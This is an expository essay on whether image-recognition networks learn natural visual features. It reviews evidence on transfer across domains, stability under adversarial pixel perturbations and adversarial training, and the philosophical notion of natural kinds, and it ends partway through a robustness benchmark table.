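# Whether neural networks learn natural visual features: transfer across domains, stability under tiny input changes, and natural kinds

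## Learned features, transfer, small perturbations and natural kinds

An image-recognition network is a computer program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "heron" or "pneumonia". Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network correctly labels a large collection of examples. In the process, the network develops its own internal measurements of images, which researchers call features, without anyone specifying which visual properties to use. Some features respond to things people have words for, such as fur or wheels, while others respond to patterns that no person would notice.

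Researchers commonly test whether a learned feature is useful beyond its training images in two ways. They try it on images from elsewhere, and they alter an image by an amount too small to see and measure how much the feature changes. Philosophers ask which ways of sorting things follow real divisions in the world and which are merely convenient, and they call the real divisions natural kinds. Whether a feature that passes both tests corresponds to a natural kind depends partly on experiments and partly on what one takes a natural kind to be.

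### From pixels to features

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, that makes 150,528 numbers. In the most common design, each unit in the first layer multiplies a small patch of these values by learned weights, adds up the products, and outputs the total if it is above zero. A unit with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives a large output at a vertical edge. The next layer does the same to the outputs of the first, so its units can respond to combinations of edges, and units in much later layers can respond to beaks or wheels. During training, a program computes the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of labelled images, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

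Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that takes an image and returns a number. One of their examples measures how furry an image is. The definition also covers the brightness of a single pixel and the output of a unit fifty layers deep. A layer's representation of an image is the full set of feature values that the layer assigns to it. The last step of a typical classifier only multiplies each value in the second-to-last layer by a weight, adds up the results and picks a label from the totals. Ilyas and colleagues therefore treat the values in that layer as the features a deep classifier uses.

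A person can learn very little by looking at two thousand such values. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed using linear probes to interpret them. The experimenter freezes the network, runs labelled images through it, records the values at one layer, and trains a separate classifier that can only weight those values and add them up. If this simple classifier predicts the labels well, the layer holds the relevant information in a form that is easy to use. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because probes take readings without altering the network's weights.

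They tested the probe on ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. The probe's error was 0.99 at the raw pixels, 0.94 after the first block of layers, 0.69 around the middle and 0.31 after the last block. The layers can't add information about the picture, but they rearrange what the pixels contain in a way that makes the category easier for the probe to identify. Similarly, a printout of an image file's raw code contains all the information in a photograph of a lion, but a person reading it wouldn't recognize the lion.

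A good probe score does not by itself show that training added anything to a layer. On a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random, untrained weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. On ResNet-50, they also shrank each layer's output before probing it, by pooling every channel over the whole image, which probably explains some of the early layers' poor scores. A probe can also show only that a layer contains information, not that the network uses it.

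### Domains and transfer

An experimenter can test transfer by fitting a probe to images and labels that were not used to train the network. A domain is a source of images with its own subjects, cameras, styles or conditions, such as holiday photographs, pencil sketches or chest X-rays from one hospital. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, points out that most machine learning has traditionally assumed that examples are independent and identically distributed, which in practice means that training and test images come from the same pool. Distribution shift is the failure of that assumption. The mix of images and labels changes when, for example, a hospital buys a new scanner or someone feeds sketches to a network trained on photographs. A feature transfers if it remains useful after such a change.

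Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, describe the most basic test of transfer. They pass every image of a new dataset through a network trained on ImageNet, keep the values from the second-to-last layer, and train a linear classifier on them. With ordinary ImageNet networks, this gave an accuracy of 91.8% on a dataset of flowers and 38.5% on a dataset of aircraft, so how well features transfer depends on the target dataset. It also depends on the layer. Alain and Bengio cite good arguments that the filters in the first layers would be useful for almost any collection of images, while the last layers are specific to the training dataset. The linear classifier in the test by Salman and colleagues learns from labels in the new dataset. A stricter test uses the whole network unchanged, including its final step, and counts its errors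 in the new domain.

Distribution shift does the most damage to spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training data but aren't part of the object. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, mapped the pixels that most influenced the output of a network trained to name bird species. The maps included regions outside the bird, such as a hummingbird feeder. A feeder is good evidence that the photograph shows a hummingbird, but it doesn't determine what kind of bird the animal is.

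### Perturbations too small to notice

The best-known picture in this field is a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph that the network GoogLeNet classified correctly and computed, for each pixel value, whether raising it or lowering it would increase the network's loss. Then they moved every value by the same tiny amount, ε = 0.007, in the harmful direction:

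$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the image, y its label, θ the network's weights and J the loss. The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the picture, reports that the network classified the image as "panda" with 57.7% confidence before the change and as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after it. Each pixel value changes only slightly, but all the changes push the output in the same direction.

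The 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, after GoogLeNet converts the pixels to its own scale. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* adds that the experimenters altered the 32-bit numbers fed to the network by too little to change the 8-bit picture. A screen would therefore show no difference.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to the input, chosen to make the network err, whose size stays within a budget ε. A norm measures that size. The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers usually state maximum-norm budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8, about 3% of the full range, so a value of 120 can end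 up anywhere from 112 to 128.

Perturbation budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly. Salman and colleagues train some of their networks with a Euclidean budget of 3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 of them, each value changes by about 2/255. But a Euclidean budget also allows the change to be concentrated in a few pixels.

People can often see a perturbation of 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people to judge bird photographs, some clean and some perturbed at 1, 2, 4 or 8/255. The participants almost always missed the weakest perturbations, but they recognised most perturbed images from 4/255 upwards and over 80% at 8/255. They had been shown sample perturbations and were looking for more, so these figures overstate what a casual viewer would notice. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, a 2019 study of networks that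 locate people's joints, reported milder judgements from 36 people who compared originals and perturbed copies side by side. Their average rating for perturbations of up to 8/255 lay between "imperceptible" and "perceptible difference but not annoying", and it approached "annoying" only at 16/255 and 32/255. So 8/255, which Redgrave and Czajka describe as the typical budget in research, is close to the threshold of what people can see.

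No norm on pixels matches human vision. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives examples of the mismatch. Rotating or shifting a photograph slightly produces a change with a large norm, since nearly every pixel takes on its neighbour's value, yet people can hardly tell the two pictures apart. Erasing a few important edges produces a change with a small norm that anyone can see. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reported a behavioural test in which no norm in the family that includes the maximum and Euclidean norms fit human perception. The same paper surveyed 32 publications on attacks. Of these, 27 used pixel norms, and half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had.

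There may be better measures than pixel norms of how visible a change to an image is. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reported a correlation of r = 0.94 between how visible people found several kinds of perturbation and LPIPS, a distance computed from a network's internal features. Using LPIPS is a little circular, though, if the question is whether network features resemble human ones. Most experiments have used pixel norms, which are easy to compute with, so their results concern stability within a norm ball, a weaker requirement than stability under every change people overlook.

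### Training against the worst perturbation

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network stable. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In this formula, the inner maximum is the highest loss L that any change within the budget ε can cause for an image x with label y. The expectation E averages this worst-case loss over the distribution D of images and labels. The outer minimum is over the network's weights θ, so training minimizes this average. Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary training.

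Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and pulls any value outside the budget back to its boundary. On small images, Redgrave and Czajka take ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The program then updates the weights on the perturbed images and moves to the next batch. A network with a low worst-case loss would be provably safe within the budget, but the search can't rule out perturbations worse than those it finds. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on individual images and found that the losses clustered tightly, which is encouraging evidence but not proof.

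From here on, a robust model is a network that has gone through adversarial training, and a standard model is one that has not. The adversarial training objective doesn't refer to objects, parts or human judgement, so anything a robust model learns about birds comes from the labels and the size of the perturbation budget.

### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues turned the contrast into definitions for single features. Take a task with two labels, y = +1 for waterbirds and y = −1 for land birds, and rescale every feature f so that its average is 0 and its variance 1. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

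$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

The product y·f(x) is positive whenever the sign of the feature agrees with the label. Its average therefore measures how well the feature goes with the label, and with this scaling it cannot exceed 1. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

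The set Δ(x) contains the permitted perturbations of x, and "inf" is the lowest value the product can take over that set. The adversary can choose a perturbation separately for each image, and the feature must still agree with the label on average.

Suppose, for illustration, that two features each score 0.6 on ordinary images. Perturbations within the allowed size can lower the first feature's score by at most 0.2, to 0.4, so it is robustly useful. They can lower the second feature's score by 1.5, to −0.9, so that it points to the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues call the second kind of feature useful but non-robust. Standard training does not select against it, because both features lower the ordinary loss equally well. Li, Wang and colleagues later disputed, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), whether such features are real in any sense that doesn't depend on the training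 method.

The definitions are coarse. A feature whose score drops from 0.6 to 0.01 under perturbation still counts as robust. Ilyas and colleagues also concede that one can, in theory, construct a non-robust feature by adding a useless, unstable quantity to a perfectly stable feature, though few people would mean this by "non-robust".

They do make it easy to see how stability and transfer differ. Testing stability means keeping the distribution D and putting the worst δ into the formula, while testing transfer means leaving the images unperturbed and replacing D with the new domain's distribution, D′. A robustly useful feature is guaranteed to stay useful in the new domain only if D′ differs from D by no more than changes within the budget. Going from photographs to sketches changes pixels far more than that.

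### What a natural kind is

A natural kind is a grouping that reflects structure in the world, so that what someone learns from known members carries over to new ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* lists fundamental particles, chemical elements and biological species as standard examples, and Daly's *Natural kinds* (2011) contrasts rabbits and gold with the contents of dustbins. Khalidi's *Natural Kinds* (2024) explains the difference by noting that a category like "dog" picks out a cluster of properties, whereas "round and green things" includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, which share only those two properties. Philosophers from Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine to Richard Boyd have disagreed about what makes a grouping fit for such inference. On any of these views, a feature that tracks a kind ought to transfer, because a heron has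 long legs and a sharp bill whether it is on a lake, on a lawn or in a museum case. The feature ought also to be stable, since a picture of a heron still shows a heron after each pixel value changes by 3%. But the case for stability is weaker, because it assumes that the marks of the kind show up in the image strongly enough to outweigh the pixel changes, and some marks are faint.

### A bird classifier with four features

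A hypothetical classifier separates waterbirds from land birds. Its training photographs come from one website, where nearly all the waterbirds are on lakes. Most of the waterbird pictures come from one photographer, whose camera leaves a faint grid when it compresses the file. The new domain is a set of museum photographs of the same species, taken indoors with other cameras and sharp enough to show the plumage.

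| Feature | Small perturbations | New domain | Belongs to the bird? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body shape | Stable: the outline covers many pixels and contrasts with what surrounds it | Transfers: the specimens have the same build | Yes |
| Water background | Stable: no change within the budget turns a lake into a lawn | Does not transfer: the museum has no lakes | No |
| Real fine feather texture | Unstable: the differences in brightness are smaller than the budget | Transfers: the specimens have the same feathers | Yes |
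| Camera compression pattern | Unstable: a perturbation can erase the grid or draw it in | Does not transfer: other cameras leave other traces | No |

All four features are useful on the website's own pictures, and between them they show every combination of test results. The water background is spurious but completely stable under tiny input changes. The feather texture is as much a part of the bird as its shape, and it fails the stability test only because it is faint. Adversarial training on the website's photographs would therefore discourage the network from relying on the texture but not from relying on the water background.

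Redgrave and Czajka designed a training method around a case much like the feather case. They kept the training perturbations off the bird so that a network could keep using fragile detail there. On unperturbed photographs of 200 bird species, a ResNet-50 reached 73.7% accuracy without adversarial training, 34.6% after ordinary adversarial training, and 52.3% when the perturbations avoided the bird. Weakening the perturbations in any way may be enough to produce this gain over ordinary adversarial training, since a rival method in the same comparison reached 53.2% with milder perturbations applied regardless of where the bird was.

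The table also simplifies stability and transfer in ways that matter for real networks. Stability is a property of the function a network computes, not of the thing in the picture. Body shape is easy to measure stably, but a network may measure it in a way that lets a small perturbation change the result. Whether a feature transfers depends on the new pictures. All four features would have transferred if the new pictures had shown waterbirds on lakes and land birds on lawns, taken with the same cameras as before.

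## Benchmark evidence on transfer to new datasets and domains

In the bird example, the properties of all four features were known in advance. Nobody has a list of a real network's features and their properties, so researchers use the network's accuracy on new images to infer what transfers.

### Early and late layers

*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) measured transfer one layer at a time. The researchers randomly divided ImageNet's thousand categories into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first few layers of network A into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from scratch on B. If the new network did as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied features were general enough to work for categories they had not been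 trained on.

A drop in accuracy could also come from separating neighbouring layers that had adjusted to each other during training, since new upper layers may fail to rediscover that adjustment on top of frozen ones. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from network B and retrained the rest on the same task. Because the task had not changed, any loss came from splitting the network.

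Networks trained on one half alone reached 62.5% accuracy. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly, the third lost a little, and layers four to seven lost more. The control showed that cutting the network caused most of the loss at layers three to five. Specialisation to the old categories was the main cause only at layers six and seven, so the middle layers were less specialised than the raw transfer scores suggested.

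A random split leaves several kinds of cat in each half, which makes transfer easy. Yosinski and colleagues also tried a harder split that separated 551 man-made categories from 449 natural ones. Copying seven layers lowered accuracy by 25 points on this split, compared with 8 on the random split. Even so, the copied features did much better than random, untrained weights, which brought accuracy close to chance once three layers used them.

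When the copied layers continued to learn on the new half, the networks ended up 1.6 points more accurate on average than networks trained on the new half alone, and extra training time did not explain the gain. But both halves came from ImageNet, so the experiment tested transfer to new categories more than transfer to a new domain.

### New photographs of familiar objects

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure as closely as they could, with the same categories but new photographs. Networks were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it than on the original test set. Networks that did better on the original set had smaller drops. This suggests that the drop did not come from years of tuning networks to the original test images, which should have affected the newest networks most. Recht's group concluded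 that the new photographs were probably slightly harder. A small difference in how people select photographs can apparently reduce accuracy a lot, even when nobody intends to change the domain.

For the 2019 dataset ObjectNet, Andrei Barbu and colleagues had people photograph household objects at home, with instructions that varied the room, the viewpoint and the object's rotation. A chair might lie on its back, or a hammer on a bed. Networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Since a chair on its back has the same parts as an upright one, much of their ImageNet accuracy must have depended on how people usually place and photograph things.

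John Miller and colleagues compared many networks at once in 2021, plotting each network's accuracy on its home test set against its accuracy on a new one. On suitably scaled axes the points fell close to a straight line. The relation was weaker for some synthetic corruptions and for tissue slides from different hospitals, but where it held, one could predict a network's accuracy elsewhere from its accuracy at home. Researchers now often measure how far a network f lies above the line β fitted to ordinary ImageNet networks:

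$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{home}}(f)\big)$$

This quantity separates networks that are better at recognition overall from those that lose unusually little accuracy in the new domain. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with adversarial perturbations. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that networks with the same kind of training data lie along a common line, and that changing the data can move the line. They also cite evidence that architecture and training objective make little difference to it. If that holds generally, the most promising way to improve transfer is to change the training images.

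### Shortcuts and the dispute over texture

Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised the term "shortcut learning" for one explanation of these losses. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on test images from the same source as the training images but fails elsewhere, because it relies on something other than what people wanted the network to learn. In the bird example, relying on the water background is a shortcut.

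Texture became the most famous suspected shortcut after Geirhos and colleagues published an experiment in 2019. They used a style-transfer program to give one kind of object the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People mostly classified the images by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks, the common design built from small local filters, are biased towards texture.

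Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the program spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so it covered more area than the shape. The supposed texture also carried colour and bits of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. More fundamentally, a forced choice between two conflicting cues shows which one a network favours, but doesn't measure how much it needs either on a normal photograph.

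Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid of tiles and shuffling them. A 3×3 grid breaks up the overall outline, while a 6×6 grid also breaks up parts such as heads and wheels. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the same pictures into 16 categories. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that each kept.

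| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept only 27.6% of its accuracy under the 6×6 shuffle, which leaves texture within each tile intact, so the network can't have been relying on texture alone. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape.

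The cues are harder to rank from these numbers than that conclusion suggests, because the treatments differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in ImageNet pictures, while the 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Comparing people and networks under the same treatment is safer. With smoothing, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost about 2%, so the network depended on fine surface detail more than people did. The modern ResNet-50 has the same architecture and lost only 13%, which is good evidence against the idea that convolutional networks are bound to favour texture. Part of its improvement may come from training on altered images that resembled the test treatments, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge.

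Texture is a useful feature in some domains, even though it can mislead a network about objects such as boats. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks separately on medical and satellite images. Most of the medical networks depended heavily on colour, while the satellite networks' performance fell most when texture was removed. A field or a residential area has no characteristic outline when seen from above, but its surface pattern is a good guide to what it is.

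### Training for invariance across domains

If shortcuts change from one domain to another, a network trained on several domains could in principle learn to ignore them. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues formalised this idea in 2019 as invariant risk minimisation:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e$$

Here e runs over the training domains, Φ turns an image into features, w is the classifier on top, and R_e is the average loss in domain e. The constraint requires the same w to be the best classifier for each domain separately. Suppose 95% of waterbirds are on lakes in one photo collection and 60% in another. The best weight for the water background then differs between the two, so a representation that lets the classifier use water violates the constraint, while one based on body shape can satisfy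 it. Other methods have a similar aim and train the network to produce features with the same statistics in every domain.

In 2021, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared such methods under equal conditions and found that ordinary training on images pooled from several domains did about as well. No method beat it by more than about a point, although earlier published results had looked encouraging. Their test suite, DomainBed, trains each method on several domains, such as photographs and paintings, and tests it on one left out. Every method gets the same network and the same amount of tuning. How the settings are chosen also matters, because choosing them by looking at the test domain uses information about images that are supposed to be unseen.

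A likely reason is that a handful of training domains can't rule out many shortcuts. If every available collection shows waterbirds on lakes equally often, water is as invariant as body shape, so the constraint doesn't exclude it. DomainBed is strong evidence that the methods tested did not find many more stable relations than ordinary training does, but it doesn't refute the principle that such relations should transfer.

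### How CLIP and DINO learn, and where their features work

Larger and more varied training collections brought bigger gains. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from images paired with text. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the text. Training makes the two lists similar for matching pairs and different for mismatched ones. A user can then classify an image without training a probe, by writing a caption for each possible label and choosing the caption whose list is most similar to the image's.

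DINO, a family of networks from Meta, learns without captions or labels. During training, a student network and a teacher network receive different crops of the same photograph. *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026) explains that the student learns to match the teacher's output, while the teacher's weights follow a moving average of the student's. For example, a student that receives only a heron's bill has to match the teacher's output for a crop showing most of the bird, which encourages features that connect parts to wholes.

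In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled the method to 6.7 billion weights. They selected 1.689 billion images from about 17 billion public Instagram images for balanced coverage of visual subjects, then added several public datasets and images that resembled chosen reference datasets. With the main network frozen, their system scored 66.1 on the standard accuracy measure for locating objects in COCO. It scored 63.0 on ADE20k, where the task is to label every pixel and the score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. They report that both results beat specialised systems whose builders had retrained the whole network for the task.

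The features that serve whole images and those that serve individual regions did not improve together. During long training runs, accuracy at naming the main object kept rising, but accuracy at labelling pixels began to fall after about 200,000 steps. Patches that had nothing to do with each other had started to receive similar features. Siméoni and colleagues repaired this with an extra loss that they call Gram anchoring:

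$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}}=\left\|X_SX_S^{\top}-X_GX_G^{\top}\right\|_F^2$$

Each row of X_S holds the current network's features for one patch, scaled to length 1, and X_G holds those of an earlier version of the network. Multiplying each matrix by its own transpose gives the similarity between every pair of patches. The loss therefore preserves the earlier pattern of similarities while allowing the features to change. Saying that DINOv3's features "transfer" without naming the task is too coarse, because during the same training run they got better for one use and worse for another.

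Siméoni and colleagues tested how much the choice of training images matters by training the network for a shorter period on each of several collections. With unselected images, it scored 84.8% on ImageNet, 70.3% on ObjectNet and 70.1% on iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal species. Selecting images for balanced coverage raised the iNaturalist score to 81.3%, and selecting images similar to the reference datasets raised it to 86.0%. With the full mixture, it scored 87.2%, 72.8% and 87.0% on the three datasets. The ObjectNet score was then about 14 points below the ImageNet score, a much smaller gap than the 40 to 45 points of 2019. But 10% of the training steps used only ImageNet images, so ImageNet is no longer a new dataset for DINOv3.

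Siméoni and colleagues report excellent results from applying the DINOv3 training method to satellite imagery. These results show that the method works in a distant domain, but they don't show that features learned from Instagram images transfer to it.

*Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested frozen features on telling real photographs from the output of ten commercial image generators, a task far from anything in their training objective. CLIP's features gave 55.9% accuracy and DINOv3's gave 73.4%. Adapting CLIP to the task on more than 300,000 images lowered its accuracy by 6.3 points, probably because it learned the traces of particular generators. Huang and colleagues suggest that CLIP's captions direct it towards what a picture shows and away from subtle visual regularities. But DINOv3 is also much newer, so the comparison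 doesn't isolate the effect of captions.

Researchers were still building on DINOv3 in August 2026. *GramLoop* (2026) tries to correct DINOv3's patch features while the network is in use. It cites earlier findings that large segmentation networks are sensitive to realistic disturbances and that object detectors lose accuracy under natural shifts.

### Removing the new domain from the training data

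The main objection to these successes is that web-scale training data already contains the supposedly new domains. ImageNet networks are trained almost entirely on photographs, but CLIP may have been trained on thousands of sketches of violins. If so, its high score on sketches would reflect ordinary accuracy on a domain it was trained on.

An earlier study by Mayilvahanan and others had only seemed to answer this. They removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. But about 11 million drawings, paintings and similar pictures remained, by a later count, so CLIP had still trained on images from the test domain.

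For the 2024 experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the whole domain from the training data. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, as renditions such as sketches and paintings, or as ambiguous, and used most of these labels to train a classifier that sorted a collection of 200 million images. At least 7.9% of the collection were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. They kept only the 57 million images that the classifier labelled natural with high confidence, trained CLIP from scratch on those, and compared it with CLIP trained on other collections of the same size. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed domains.

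| Training images (57 million each) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on them fell by more than half. Although the filter discarded most of the web collection, the network trained on natural images did slightly better on natural test images than the one trained on the random sample (first column), which rules out poorer training data as the cause. The relative loss also stayed much the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs alone are unlikely to close the gap.

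Some transfer remained, since 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of possible labels, although a few renditions probably slipped through the filter and helped. Networks trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Features learned from photographs are evidently useful for drawings, but a large part of CLIP's apparent transfer came from training on drawings. The experiment covers only one change of domain and one fairly small version of CLIP. DINOv3 had 17 billion Instagram images to draw on, so it is reasonable to suspect that much of its apparent transfer also came from training on images like those in the tests. Its high scores can't show whether this is so.

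### Distortions that the web does not contain

Another response to the objection is to keep the training data as it is and test networks on new kinds of images that are unlikely to be in it. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that the older benchmark ImageNet-C uses blur, noise and compression, all of which are common on the web. They designed six stranger distortions, each with five levels of strength. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, one redraws it in short vertical strokes, and one covers it with small patches cut from unrelated images. The others scatter geometric shapes over it, shift strips of it sideways, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern.

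Li and colleagues tested 58 networks on distorted images from 16 broad categories, and 19 people classified some of the same images in a laboratory. The best network, a large model called EVA, averaged 67.5% accuracy. The best human observer averaged 55.2% and the average observer 47.0%, while a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet reached 19.9%. Some images were too damaged to recognise, but many low scores had another cause. Training one large network on the distortions raised its accuracy on the vertical strokes from 51.2% to 93.6%, so those images still contained enough information to classify most of them.

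These results are the best evidence here that newer networks can handle conditions they were not trained on. They also weaken any claim that large networks only reproduce what was in their web training data. But the leading networks had trained on ImageNet, and the test images were distorted photographs from its validation set, so apart from the distortion they showed the same kinds of objects photographed in the same ways.

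It is also unclear which features the networks used. At full strength, the pasted patches hid about 92% of the object on average, and some networks still chose the right category. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks relied on what remained of the background, which would mean they used features that don't belong to the object. EVA's training may also have helped it, since networks of its type learn by filling in hidden parts of images. But that can't be the whole explanation, because BEiT-v2, which was trained in a similar way, scored only 11.8% when geometric shapes covered the picture.

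### From a network's score to its features

A benchmark can show that a network keeps its accuracy on a particular new dataset, but linking that score to a feature requires more evidence. For example, a network that fails on ObjectNet may lack features for an overturned chair, or it may compute them but give them too little weight in its final step. Training a linear probe on labelled ObjectNet images would help separate these cases, because a good result would show that the network already computed the features.

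A probe's score depends on how the experimenter prepares the features. Al-Zyoud and El Saddik (2026), in *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection*, trained linear probes on frozen features from a small DINOv3 network to detect faked face videos. They measured AUC, the probability that the probe gives a random fake a higher score than a random real video, so guessing gives 0.5. With the network's default scaling, the probe scored 0.784 on its home dataset and 0.660 and 0.713 on two others. Rescaling the same features using statistics of the home dataset gave a similar score at home, 0.777, but only 0.540 and 0.557 on the other two. On a larger DINOv3 network, however, this second method scored best at home and on one of the two outside datasets, so neither method consistently transfers better.

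Success is also ambiguous, because different features can produce the same correct label. Altering the images directly tests which features the network needs. Huang and colleagues did this for the detection of generated images. Blanking out half of each picture's patches lowered DINOv3's score by only 0.1 points on average, while shuffling neighbouring patches lowered it by 5.6. The useful signal was therefore more in how the parts of a picture fit together than in any particular patch. This signal transferred across ten generators, but only tests on new generators can show whether it is common to generated images in general or specific to current generators.

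## Benchmark evidence on stability under small perturbations

A transfer benchmark tests every network on the same fixed set of images. Testing stability instead requires a search for the worst perturbation, which differs from network to network and from image to image. The score therefore depends partly on how good the search is.

### Measuring the worst case

The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of n test images that a network f labels correctly under every change within the budget:

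$$\text{robust accuracy}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong, so an image counts as a failure if even one perturbation makes the label wrong. As in adversarial training, the search can miss the worst perturbation, so most published figures are upper limits on the true value.

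Many defences once looked sound because they were tested with weak searches for harmful perturbations. Most searches use the gradient, which indicates how the loss changes as each pixel value changes. A defence can make the gradient useless without making the network stable. Rounding the pixel values, for example, makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, and adding random noise changes its direction at each step. The search then misses harmful perturbations that still exist. In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues examined nine newly published defences and found that seven depended on this effect. They broke six completely and the seventh partly.

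In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, a package of four searches with fixed settings, so that researchers don't have to tune the search when testing their own defence. One of the four uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. An image counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly after all four searches.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, opened in the same year. Its organisers counted more than 2,000 papers on adversarial robustness at the time and wrote that it was still unclear which approaches worked. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that the leaderboard excludes networks that use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because testing them properly takes more care and resources.

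Four published defences near the bottom of the RobustBench table label 89 to 94% of unperturbed images correctly, but their robust accuracy is between 0 and 1.35%. AutoAttack can overestimate robust accuracy. It measured 18.50% for one 2020 defence, but a more thorough search cut that to 7.40%. In 2024, it measured 75.28% for MeanSparse, enough for first place, but a search adapted to the method lowered that to 73.10%, which put MeanSparse second. For one small network, a mathematical proof shows that robust accuracy is at least 32.24%. AutoAttack measured 32.64%, so it overestimated this network's robust accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. However, the network labels only 44.73% of unperturbed images correctly.

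### Current accuracies on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The most popular test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. The CIFAR-10 figures below come from RobustBench, and the ImageNet figures come from the 2026 experiments by Huang, Chen and Lin.

| Test | Network | Unperturbed images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Standard model | 94.78% | 0.0% |
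| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues' robust model | 87.14% | 44.04% |
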